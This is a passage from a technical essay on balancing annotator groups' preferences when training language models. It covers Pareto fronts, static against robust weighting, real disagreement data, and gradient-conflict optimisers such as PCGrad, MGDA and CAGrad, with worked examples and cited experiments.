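The proof also covers only the loss that training minimises. Held-out losses may improve together while training losses trade off, as Xin and colleagues found after replacing Chinese with Romanian, which had far fewer examples. In RLHF, the training objective for each group is the reward minus the KL penalty. A model can earn more raw reward from every group by drifting further from the reference model, without improving the penalised objective.

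The baseline and its rival must also come from the same set of models and learn from the same data. A larger model, a model that receives the group's name, or a new batch of comparisons can move the front. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that a wide enough network can fit every task as well as possible at once, which reduces the front to a single point.

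Finally, every weight must be positive, because training can otherwise miss a gain for the group without weight that would cost the others nothing.

Every exact minimum lies on the front, but some points on the front may not be the minimum for any weights. Suppose only three models are attainable, with losses for the two groups of (0.3, 1.0), (0.7, 0.7) and (1.0, 0.3). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With equal weights, the two lopsided models average 0.65 and the balanced one 0.70, and with unequal weights one of the lopsided models has an even lower average. Static weighting therefore never selects the balanced model, though minimising the worst group's loss would. If the losses are convex, every point on the front is the minimum for some choice of weights. Hu and colleagues found balanced points that no weights reach in networks too narrow for their tasks. Robust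 training may therefore find a compromise that static weighting misses, but moving to it from any exact minimum still lowers one group's loss and raises the other's.

### One comparison worked through

Suppose 90% of group A and 30% of group B prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and a shared model predicts that an annotator will prefer answer 1 with probability $q$. The two losses are

$$L_A = -0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q), \qquad L_B = -0.3\ln q - 0.7\ln(1-q).$$

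If A's weight is $w$, setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives $q = 0.9w + 0.3(1-w)$, the weighted average of the two groups' preferences.

| Prediction $q$ | Weight of A that produces it | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0.346 | 2.112 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.325 | 1.643 |
| 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 1.134 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.795 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
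| 0.30 | 0 | 1.119 | 0.611 |

Between 0.3 and 0.9, raising $q$ lowers A's loss and raises B's, so every prediction in that range is on the front. Moving from weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to equal weights raises A's loss by 0.176 and lowers B's by 0.340. A's loss therefore rises by 0.52 for each unit that B's falls, which is within the limits of 0.25 and 1.

Robust reweighting would go further, to $q = 0.5$, where the worst group's loss is lowest and the model gives both answers equal probability. The same happens with any two groups whose majorities prefer opposite answers, because their losses are equal only at 0.5.

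A model that predicts 0.95 is off the front. It is more confident in answer 1 than even group A's choices justify, so lowering the prediction to 0.90, or to any other value between 0.83 and 0.95, helps both groups. If a developer reweighted this model and its prediction fell to 0.85, both losses would fall. Making the model less confident in all its predictions, without group weights, could have achieved the same.

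Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy. At any $q$ above 0.5, the model ranks answer 1 first, which matches 90% of A's choices and 30% of B's. Moving $q$ from 0.78 to 0.60 therefore changes both groups' losses considerably but leaves their accuracies the same.

The trade shrinks as the groups agree more. The next table keeps A at 90% and varies B. The last two columns show the effect of changing the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each.

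| Share of B preferring answer 1 | Predictions on the front | Cost to A | Saving for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.176 | 0.340 |
| 60% | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.111 |
| 80% | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 90% | 0.90 only | 0 | 0 |

A loses about one-twentieth as much when the gap between the groups is 10 points instead of 60. When the groups agree completely, the front is a single point, and changing the weights affects neither group.

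When the choice is among whole answers or whole models, the groups need to agree only on which is best. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proves that if one finished model beats or ties with every other in every group, always choosing that model is also the best policy for the worst-off group, however much the groups disagree about the rest.

### Agreement, indifference and opposition

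Two groups can choose differently without wanting different things. Suppose again that 90% of A prefer answer 1, but the members of B do not care. If the annotation form makes them choose, they will split about evenly. Pooled training with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 then predicts 0.82, which gives B a loss of 0.957, well above the 0.693 it would have at a prediction of 0.5. Robust reweighting would raise B's weight and pull the prediction towards 0.5. A's loss would rise and B's would fall, but B's members would be no better off, because they were happy with either answer.

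Both groups show this kind of indifference in the small film-review test by Chakraborty and colleagues, where the majority cared only about sentiment and the minority only about length. Suppose each group picks the answer with the quality it cares about 90% of the time, and chooses at random when the answers differ only in the other quality. With an 80/20 split, the pooled data favor positive reviews 82% of the time and short ones 58% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these data then gives a review 1.52 points for being positive and only 0.32 for being short. This fits the test's result, in which the reviews were very positive but not short.

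Equal weights would make each quality worth 0.85 points. This is a trade-off when measured by group loss, because the majority's preference counts for less. But if a review's score is the sum of its points, a short, positive review scores highest under either set of weights, so the language model can still please both groups.

Disagreements are harder to resolve when groups want opposing things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. A third reply may be acceptable to both groups, but this isn't guaranteed. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), some participants wanted a model that argues against "woke" views and others wanted one that stays neutral,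 and no single answer can do both.

### How much real groups disagree

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models about topics they chose, many of them controversial. Each participant rated up to four models' answers to an opening prompt. The models' rankings differed by region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, while Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States.

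Some of these shifts are probably chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the top ten models became hard to tell apart. The groups also asked about different things, and a model can rank lower in one region because it handles that region's topics badly, which creates no conflict over any particular answer. Groups still disagreed when the prompt was the same, for instance when seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists, but that is a very small sample.

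PRISM also shows how an average can hide a trade-off. Kirk and colleagues let random samples of 100 Americans choose a favourite model, then measured how well it suited everyone else. Compared with representative samples, all-white samples chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better but suited non-white people worse. No model suited everyone. When the most popular one appeared beside three random others, 45% of American participants rated it highest, against 25% expected by chance.

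*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest study by number of people, with 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain and 28 models. Each participant compared two models in the same conversation. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55.

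But ranks can exaggerate a disagreement. Petrova and colleagues could not statistically separate many of the lower-ranked models, so a small change in win rate can move a model several places. The front depends on how much the groups differ in how often they choose each answer, which ranks do not show. The figure of 42% to 47% for the most disputed model pairs on LMArena has a similar weakness, because it measures only how often two groups favour different models. A result of 51% against 49% counts as much as 90% against 10%.

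Zhang and colleagues measured choices between answers more directly. They surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Everyone judged answers to 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. Each prompt came with a default answer from Llama 3.3, a balanced answer and two that expressed opposite values. The main contrasts were traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression.

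People within each country differed widely along both dimensions, but the five countries looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were not political. On prompts like these, weighting by country would do little to address differences in values, because most of the disagreement is between people in the same country. The countries did differ in how often people chose the default answer, from 61% in the United States to 35% in India, but the main analysis leaves those choices out.

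The survey used answers written to differ. Ordinary preference data often lacks such answers, and without them it can't show where groups disagree. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values for only 15% of prompts, and security-oriented values for 30%. When they asked the model for four answers with diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. If two groups differ over religion and neither of the answers they compare mentions it, their recorded choices may agree. A model can then appear to serve both groups well on the data, even though the groups would disagree about answers the annotators never saw.

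They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. It includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, whereas PRISM has only one annotator per prompt. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country preference dataset, reports that PRISM is heavily skewed towards Western countries. PRISM may therefore understate how much people disagree worldwide.

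People agree more readily about general rules than about specific answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. But two people who endorse a rule that a model should be respectful can still choose different answers.

### Noise within groups

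You can usually tell little about a person's opinion from their group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that, in a large American survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. The rest is variation among people with the same political views, partly real differences and partly noise.

A rough conversion shows how small the resulting conflicts are. If two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question and overall opinion is evenly split, the share of variation explained by group is the square of the gap between them. An explained share of 10% means a gap of about 32 points, such as 66% against 34%, and a share of 1.5% means about 12 points, such as 56% against 44%. Moving from weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to equal weights would raise the majority's loss by 0.043 in the first case and 0.006 in the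 second, compared with 0.176 in the invented example of 90% against 30%.

Language models that imitate survey respondents make groups look far more uniform than they are. In the same study, political views explained 60% to 69% of the models' simulated answers about gender roles, and up to about 67% of their answers about banks. This is a reason for caution about experiments with simulated annotators, such as the larger one by Chakraborty and colleagues. Real groups overlap much more, which makes them harder to separate but leaves less to trade off between them.

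People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person has a usual preference and follows it with probability $s$, they repeat themselves with probability $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, and 68% corresponds to $s = 0.8$. Two people with the same usual preferences would then also agree only 68% of the time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so their disagreements might be only this kind of noise. The tasks were different, though, and with so few comparisons the 68% could easily be off by ten points.

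Noise of this kind makes groups look more alike than they are. If everyone in group A truly prefers answer 1 and everyone in group B prefers answer 2, then with $s = 0.8$ the recorded share choosing answer 1 would be 80% in group A and 20% in group B, a gap of 60 points instead of 100. In a small sample, noise can also make groups look different when they aren't. This affects some of the differences that Zhang and colleagues found within countries. With the default answers left out, an American participant had only about three choices on each value dimension, if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone choosing at random among the three non-default answers would end up in the outer quarters of the scale about 30% of the time.

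Forced choices add to the apparent conflict by turning indifference into disagreement. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) found that two human annotators comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite ideas 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, only one of them called it a tie. If the form had not allowed ties, about half of those cases would have looked like opposition, raising apparent opposition from 10% to at least 33%.

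The frequency of ties depends on the question. Petrova and colleagues' participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when they chose an overall winner, but in 65% when they judged trust, ethics and safety. Forcing a choice on safety would therefore produce mostly random labels, and every group's loss would be high because of noise that no group weight can remove.

Separating noise from a real difference between groups takes many judgements of the same pair. If five people from each of two groups judge a pair on which opinion is evenly divided, the standard error of the gap between the groups is about 32 percentage points. Even a 20-point gap would take around 100 people per group to detect reliably. The ten annotators guaranteed for shared prompts in Community Alignment are therefore too few to measure the front for a single comparison, so any estimate of how far two groups conflict has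 to average over many comparisons.

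## Gradient conflict and what it does and does not predict

Developers can also look for conflict between groups during training, without collecting more judgements. Each training step computes a gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of two groups' losses. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call them conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so that its cosine is negative. They proposed that such conflict is a main reason models trained on several tasks do badly, and they and others designed optimisers to reduce it. If they are right, changing the groups' weights during training might help every group in a way fixed weights cannot.

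### What one step does to each group

A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta(w_A g_A + w_B g_B)$. If the step is small, group A's loss falls by $\eta$ times

$$r_A = w_A \|g_A\|^2 + w_B\, g_A \cdot g_B,$$

which is A's rate of progress. The first term comes from A's own comparisons and the second from B's. The weights sum to one, so moving a small amount of weight $\delta$ from A to B changes $r_A$ by $\delta\,(g_A \cdot g_B - \|g_A\|^2)$. A therefore progresses faster only if

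$$g_A \cdot g_B > \|g_A\|^2.$$

Moving weight from group A to group B makes A improve faster only if B's gradient is longer than A's and points in roughly the same direction. B then improves faster too, so both groups gain. A positive cosine between the gradients is not enough, because if they are equally long, A slows down whatever the angle between them.

The condition could well hold in preference tuning. Pairs that the model ranks badly get more weight in the DPO gradient, so a badly served minority may have a large gradient. If that minority mostly agrees with the majority, giving it more weight can speed up learning for both groups.

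Take $g_A = (1,0)$ and $g_B = (2,1)$. Their dot product is 2 and A's squared length is 1, so the condition holds.

| | Weights 0.8/0.2 | Weights 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined gradient | (1.2, 0.2) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| A's rate of progress | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| B's rate of progress | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Length of the combined gradient | 1.217 | 1.581 |
| A's progress per unit of length | 0.986 | 0.949 |
| B's progress per unit of length | 2.137 | 2.214 |

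Equal weights speed up progress for both groups only because they also make the step 30% longer. At equal step length, they lower A's progress from 0.986 to 0.949 and raise B's, so they trade one group against the other. Keeping the old weights and raising the learning rate by 35% would give rates of 1.62 for A and 3.51 for B, both higher than with equal weights.

This is true for any number of groups and any way of choosing the direction. Among all steps of a given length, the one along the weighted gradient gives the largest weighted sum of the groups' progress. If another step of that length sped up one group's progress and slowed no other's, its weighted sum would be larger, which is impossible. To first order, no method can improve on fixed positive weights for every group without taking a longer step. Any other advantage must come from curvature (the way the gradient changes over a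 step of realistic size), from noise in the gradients, or from where many steps lead.

Gradient conflict can hurt a group with little weight. Suppose the majority and minority gradients are equally long, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A small gradient step then raises the minority's loss if the cosine between the gradients is below −0.25. At a cosine of −0.5, the majority's loss falls at a rate of 0.7, in units of the squared gradient length, while the minority's rises at 0.2. With equal weights, both losses fall at 0.25, which is almost two thirds slower for the majority.

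### What Adam changes

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, which gives each parameter its own step size. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. So on the first step, every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. Adam turns both combined gradients, (1.2, 0.2) and (1.5, 0.5), into (1, 1), so reweighting does not change this step.

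On later steps the weights do matter, because the averages reflect many different batches. But once the averages have adjusted, multiplying all the gradients by a constant changes almost nothing, so a longer gradient loses most of its benefit. A higher learning rate still lengthens the step.

Adam also changes which gradients conflict. It rescales some directions more than others, which can turn a negative dot product between two gradients positive, or the reverse. The argument about equal step lengths still applies if both lengths and angles are measured after rescaling. The usual measure of conflict, the cosine between raw gradients, does not describe the step Adam takes. Each step also includes gradients from earlier batches, so new group weights take effect gradually.

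### Conflict during training and disagreement at the end

Two groups can have conflicting gradients even if one model would suit both perfectly. Take a model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and losses $L_A = x^2$ and $L_B = (x+2y)^2$. Both losses are zero at (0, 0). But at (1, −1), a point that training could pass through on the way there, the gradients are (2, 0) and (−2, −4), which are 117 degrees apart.

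Gradients can also point in similar directions when groups have different preferences. Suppose that 90% of group A and 60% of group B prefer answer 1, and that the model starts, as DPO does, by predicting a 50% preference for it. Raising the prediction to 60% lowers both groups' losses. Between 60% and 90%, raising it further lowers A's loss but increases B's. A developer who measured the cosine between the two groups' gradients early in training would therefore find no conflict.

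Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*. They call objectives strongly conflicting if the demands themselves compete, and give helpfulness and harmlessness in language models as an example. In weak conflict, the objectives may be compatible, but training gets stuck at a poor solution because each step uses only local information. A better optimiser could produce a Pareto gain in weak conflict, but a developer can't tell from the sign of the cosine which kind of conflict is present.

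The two groups' gradients also conflict at the end of successful training. At a minimum of the weighted loss, the combined gradient is zero, so $w_A g_A = -w_B g_B$. Unless both gradients are zero, they point in opposite directions, whichever weights the developer chose. A cosine near −1 between them can therefore mean that the model has reached the Pareto front.

### Gradient surgery, MGDA and CAGrad

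Yu and colleagues argue that gradient conflict is harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss has high curvature, but not by itself. The longer gradient then dominates the step. Because of the curvature, the step helps the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than their gradients suggest. In a two-parameter example with steep valleys, Adam stalled at a point where all three conditions held.

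Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If $g_A \cdot g_B$ is negative, it replaces $g_A$ with

$$g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B,$$

which is perpendicular to $g_B$. It treats $g_B$ the same way, using the original $g_A$, and adds the results. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are. Yu and colleagues then pass the result to Adam, whose rescaling can bring back some of the conflict that the projection removed.

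"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" proves that a PCGrad step gives a lower total loss than an ordinary step if the gradients conflict enough, their lengths differ enough and the curvature is high enough. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, an angle of about 101 degrees between them is enough conflict. If it is twice as long, the angle must be at least 143 degrees. The theorem also needs a learning rate at least twice the largest one for which the paper proves that PCGrad converges. With steps that long, ordinary training can overshoot, and a lower learning rate would be a simpler remedy.

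The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses new weights at every step so that the combined gradient is as short as possible. A small descent step along this gradient lowers every loss, and the method stops when no direction does so. MGDA tends to give more weight to the task with the shortest gradient, which may already be well fitted, whereas robust reweighting gives more weight to the group with the highest loss.

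*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAGrad, which stays closer to the average gradient $g_0$. Among all updates within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$, CAGrad picks the one that most helps the task making the least progress. Setting $c = 0$ gives ordinary training, and a very large $c$ gives the direction of MGDA. If $c$ is below 1, CAGrad provably converges to a stationary point of the average loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. Ordinary training with equal weights also stops at such points.

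For two tasks, all three methods amount to choosing weights and a step length. The next table shows their updates for the conflicting gradients $g_A = (1,0)$ and $g_B = (-1,2)$, with each update scaled as an average rather than a sum.

| Method | Update | A's share of the weight | Progress of A and B | Progress at equal step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 and 2.0 | 0 and 2.00 |
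| PCGrad | (0.4, 1.2) | 0.63 | 0.4 and 2.0 | 0.32 and 1.58 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.5, 1) | 0.67 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.45 and 1.34 |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 and 0.71 |

PCGrad appears to help group A without hurting group B, but only because its step is 26% longer. When all steps have the same length, each method in the table does better on A and worse on B than the one above it.

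The methods can still help over many steps. Liu and colleagues modified the two-parameter example and started training from five points. Ordinary training with Adam got stuck on two of the five runs, jumping between the walls of a steep valley, while PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad reached the Pareto front from all five points. The practical benefit depends on whether large networks get stuck in the same way.

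### Tests against static weights

Xin and colleagues tested this on translation from English into French and Chinese. They compared static weights with PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods that adjust the weights during training. They chose a small network so that the two languages would interfere more, which should favour these methods. For the static baseline, they trained 54 models, with nine weightings at each of six learning rates. All the models used Adam, with the same batch size, number of steps and choice of learning rates.

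Every special method reached a point on the front that static weights had already traced. Xin and colleagues plotted the weights for four of the methods. In most of those runs the weights hardly changed, so training was close to static weighting. Replacing Chinese with German gave the same result. Computing a separate gradient for each task slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5.

The methods reached different points on the front, so their ranking depended on the scoring. MGDA beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score but lost to it when the languages counted equally. A well-chosen static weighting did at least as well as either method under any scoring.

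Xin and colleagues also repeated a popular test in which a network recognises 40 attributes of celebrity faces in the CelebA dataset. Their average test errors were 9.23% for static weighting, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA. Earlier papers had reported errors from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA on the same dataset. Xin and colleagues suspect that poorly tuned baselines explain much of this disagreement.

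*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) used an even simpler baseline, the plain sum of the task losses, and added standard regularisation to limit overfitting, such as penalising large parameters or switching off random units during training. On three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks, no special optimiser consistently beat the plain sum. With 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours to train, while PCGrad and MGDA took over a week. Yu and colleagues had reported gains of more than 30 percentage points from PCGrad in reinforcement learning, but Kurin and colleagues believe the baseline in that work did badly because it did not normalise the rewards.

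They also offer an explanation for the benefits others had found. When they removed all regularisation from the CelebA test, the plain sum soon overfitted, while the special optimisers delayed overfitting, much as a penalty on large parameters would. Most methods, including the plain sum, quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict did not prevent the network from fitting the tasks. MGDA stopped further from the minimum of the summed loss, which can limit overfitting as ending training early does.

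Kurin and colleagues also tested GradDrop, a method that randomly removes gradient entries whose signs clash between tasks. When they removed entries at random without looking at their signs, the results on CelebA were almost the same, so the benefit seems to have come from the randomness rather than from reducing conflict.

Kurin and colleagues call their explanation partial. It fits small datasets better than the main translation test, where Xin and colleagues saw little overfitting. With little overfitting to reduce, the special optimisers could not help much as regularisers, and they brought no gain.

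Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, trained models with equal task weights and recorded the share of task pairs whose gradients had a negative cosine in each epoch, or pass through the data. A very high share usually accompanied a poor model, for example early in training. Below that level, the share was only weakly related to performance. Conflicts often became more common towards the end of training while the loss kept falling, as expected when a model approaches the Pareto front.

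The counts also depended heavily on how Royer and colleagues trained the model. On Taskonomy, a dataset of image-analysis tasks, changing the learning rate produced 27 times as much variance in the share of conflicts as changing the network's width. Yet the size of the network strongly affected how much the tasks interfered with one another. Batch size also affected the counts, probably because small batches give noisy gradients, and two gradients made mostly of noise have a negative cosine about half the time.

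Conflict counts did help identify tasks that fit badly together. DomainNet contains images of the same kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings. The quick drawings conflicted unusually often with the other styles and had unusually poor results in joint training. A developer could similarly use average conflict to find an unusual group of annotators, even though the count at any one step means little.

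DomainNet also resembles a setting where annotator groups have different prompts, because the task stays the same while the inputs differ. Royer and colleagues compared equal weights with PCGrad and with weights found by automatic search, trying three learning rates for each. These are the accuracies of their smallest network, in percent.

| Style | Equal weights | Searched static weights | PCGrad |
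|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 56.3 | 58.3 | 53.6 |
| Infographics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |
| Paintings | 41.0 | 41.3 | 37.3 |
| Quick drawings | 60.7 | 63.6 | 55.6 |
| Photographs | 55.6 | 60.4 | 50.4 |
| Sketches | 46.6 | 45.0 | 41.5 |

PCGrad did worse than equal weights on all six styles. The searched weights raised the average and improved four styles, but did worse on infographics and sketches. Royer and colleagues caution that PCGrad's designers did not intend it for this setting. On eight groups of CelebA attributes, the averages for static weights, PCGrad and CAGrad were within about 0.1 points of one another.

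### Balanced solutions that static weights miss

Hu and colleagues accept Xin and colleagues' experimental results, but defend the special optimisers because these can find balanced compromises that static weights can miss.

Hu and colleagues analyse a linear network that predicts several quantities from the same input. In the narrowest version, the shared layer reduces the input to a single number, and each task multiplies that number by its own coefficient. With three tasks, the attainable results form four curved surfaces, one for each way the coefficients can agree or differ in sign. Some of these surfaces may meet at a point where all three tasks perform moderately well. From there, the weighted loss slopes downwards in a different direction on each surface, so training with fixed weights moves away from that point. Hu and colleagues call this gradient disagreement. It concerns the slope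 of one weighted loss on different surfaces, whereas gradient conflict compares the gradients of two tasks' losses at the same point.

For this narrowest network, they also prove when static weights can reach the whole front. Static weights suffice if no two tasks' best possible predictions are negatively correlated, possibly after reversing the sign of some of them. Two tasks always meet this condition, so static weights can fall short only with three or more. If the signs of the correlations were independent coin flips, the condition would hold with probability 1/2 for three tasks and 1/64 for five.

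Hu and colleagues tested this on data from a robot arm, using a network with a shared layer of width one to predict three of the arm's torques. They trained with 100,000 random weightings, and the solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well and the rest did badly. MGDA found a balanced solution between these clusters. This is good evidence that the problem exists outside the theory, but the network was linear and extremely narrow. Xin and colleagues' main translation tests had only two tasks, so they were not well suited to revealing the problem.

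Choosing at random between two trained models also fills the gap. In the earlier example with three attainable models, static weights never selected the balanced one, which had a loss of 0.70 for both groups. Tossing a coin between the two lopsided models gives each group a lower expected loss, 0.65. Hu and colleagues show that static weights can reach the whole front when such random choices are allowed. However, each answer still comes from a model that serves one group badly.

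### Language models with several objectives

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to language models, mostly to balance objectives such as helpfulness and brevity rather than groups of people. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses MGDA with rescaled gradients in RLHF, and cites Hu and colleagues on the limits of static weights. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) does nearly the opposite of MGDA by letting an objective get worse for a while if this may lead to a better result for all of them. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) limits how far the gradient for user preferences can interfere with the gradient for accuracy and completeness, so any loss falls on user preferences.

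Lu and Jiang (2026) make the broadest comparison in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They used reinforcement learning to train models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, and tested ten ways of combining the three rewards, including MGDA and their own method, COVER. Of 30 runs on three small models, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. Eighteen of these runs were on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, trained the same way, only static weighting caused interference.

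Unstable training alone does not explain the drop in accuracy. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone, it ended at 53.5%, against 35.9% with all three objectives and static weights. Removing gradient conflict with MGDA did not prevent the drop. The model lost 42 percentage points from its peak accuracy, more than with any other method. Lu and Jiang also found interference where the gradients did not strongly conflict.

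They propose a different first-order measure, based on rewards. Let $s$ be the weighted sum of the rewards. A small step that raises $s$, with a KL penalty, multiplies the probability of each answer by about $1 + \eta(s - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the model's average score on that prompt. The expected reward for objective $m$ then changes by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \ne m} w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

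This has the same form as the rate of progress $r_A$, with a variance instead of the squared length and a covariance instead of the dot product. An objective therefore improves if answers with high total scores also tend to score well on it.

The measure predicted some failures and missed others. In an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total score on 42% of prompts, and it ended 0.04 lower while compliance with the instructions rose by 0.19. In mathematics, accuracy fell from 50% to 36% although negative covariances were almost absent. In a summarisation task, coverage of the source text fell from 0.24 to 0.05 with negative covariances on only 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang say the measure missed these failures because the law describes a single step, not where training ends up.

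COVER raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. At the highest target tested, final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. At that target, accuracy had 74% of the total weight. The static baseline appears to use equal weights, so this comparison does not show whether fixing accuracy's weight near 74% from the start would have worked as well. Lu and Jiang tried unequal fixed weights in the instruction-following test, and most of those weightings improved one objective at the expense of another.

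Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, gave static weights a fairer test. They applied a modified CAGrad to DPO losses for two objectives and compared it with a weighted sum of the same losses at the same five weightings. Unmodified CAGrad often gave too much influence to the objective with the smaller weight, so they capped each objective's share of the correction at its chosen weight. In one experiment, the objectives were the quality and the brevity of summaries. The summary preferred for quality was the longer one in 60% of the 92,858 examples, so the conflict was in the data itself.

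The modified CAGrad produced a better Pareto front than the weighted sum on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. With 80% of the weight on quality, all the methods improved quality on Llama, but only the modified CAGrad also improved brevity. This is the strongest sign in these studies that handling gradient conflict can help two objectives at once in preference tuning.

The baseline's weights were therefore well covered, but the rest of its tuning is less clear. Chen, Li and colleagues searched for the best correction size $c$ for each model family and settled on values from 0.4 to 0.8. The main text describes no similar search over learning rates for the weighted sum. Their method adds a correction of length $c\|g_0\|$ to the weighted gradient, so with $c = 0.4$ the combined gradient can be up to 40% longer. An optimiser such as Adam would remove much of that difference, but with plain gradient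 steps the two methods would effectively train at different speeds.

Their convergence theorem also limits how the result can be explained. It shows that, with small enough steps, the modified CAGrad can settle only at stationary points of the same weighted loss that the baseline minimises. If both methods had finished training, the better front would have to come from reaching a different stationary point, or from the difference between the training loss and the held-out preference margins that Chen, Li and colleagues measured. If either method had not finished, the baseline may have been further from convergence.

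## Model capacity and whether the model knows the group

Training can minimise the losses of two groups with different preferences at the same time if the model has enough capacity to meet both sets of demands and can identify which group it is answering. The group weights then have no effect on where training ends. If either condition fails, training has to trade one group's loss against the other's, and the weights determine which group the result favours.

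### One shared direction or two

Hu and colleagues derive the exact capacity condition for linear networks. A shared layer turns each input into $q$ numbers, and each of $k$ tasks has its own output layer, or head, that combines these numbers into a prediction. Let $\hat y_i$ be the best linear prediction for task $i$, written as a vector with one entry per training example. The shared layer's outputs span a space of at most $q$ dimensions. A task reaches its lowest possible loss if $\hat y_i$ lies in that space, and its loss rises with the squared length of the part outside it.

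If $q$ is at least $k$, the layer has room for every task's direction. The Pareto front is then a single point, which training reaches with any positive task weights. If $q$ is smaller than $k$, the tasks compete for the layer's limited capacity.

Suppose the best predictions for two tasks are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. A single shared direction at an angle $\varphi$ to one task's best prediction explains a fraction $\cos^2\varphi$ of its squared length.

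| Shared layer | Weights of A and B | A explained | B explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, along A's target | 1 and 0 | 100% | 25% |
| One direction, 7 degrees from A's target | 0.8 and 0.2 | 98.5% | 36.1% |
| One direction, halfway between the targets | 0.5 and 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| Two directions | any positive weights | 100% | 100% |

With one direction, when the weights move from 0.8 and 0.2 to equal, A loses 23.5 points and B gains 38.9. With two directions, the same change has no effect. Wide layers therefore remove the trade-off, but they also prevent reweighting from lowering training loss, since neither group's loss can fall further. Extra weight on a noisy group that doesn't benefit from it also does no harm to the others if the groups don't compete for parameters and training reaches the minimum.

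The angle between the targets matters as well as the width of the layer. If the targets are only 10 degrees apart, the halfway direction explains 99% of each. If they are 180 degrees apart, one direction explains both completely, because one head can reverse the sign. A group that likes long answers and a group that likes short ones could therefore share a single measure of length, as long as each had its own head. The width needed depends on the number of independent directions, so five groups whose preferences differ along only two dimensions need a layer of width two.

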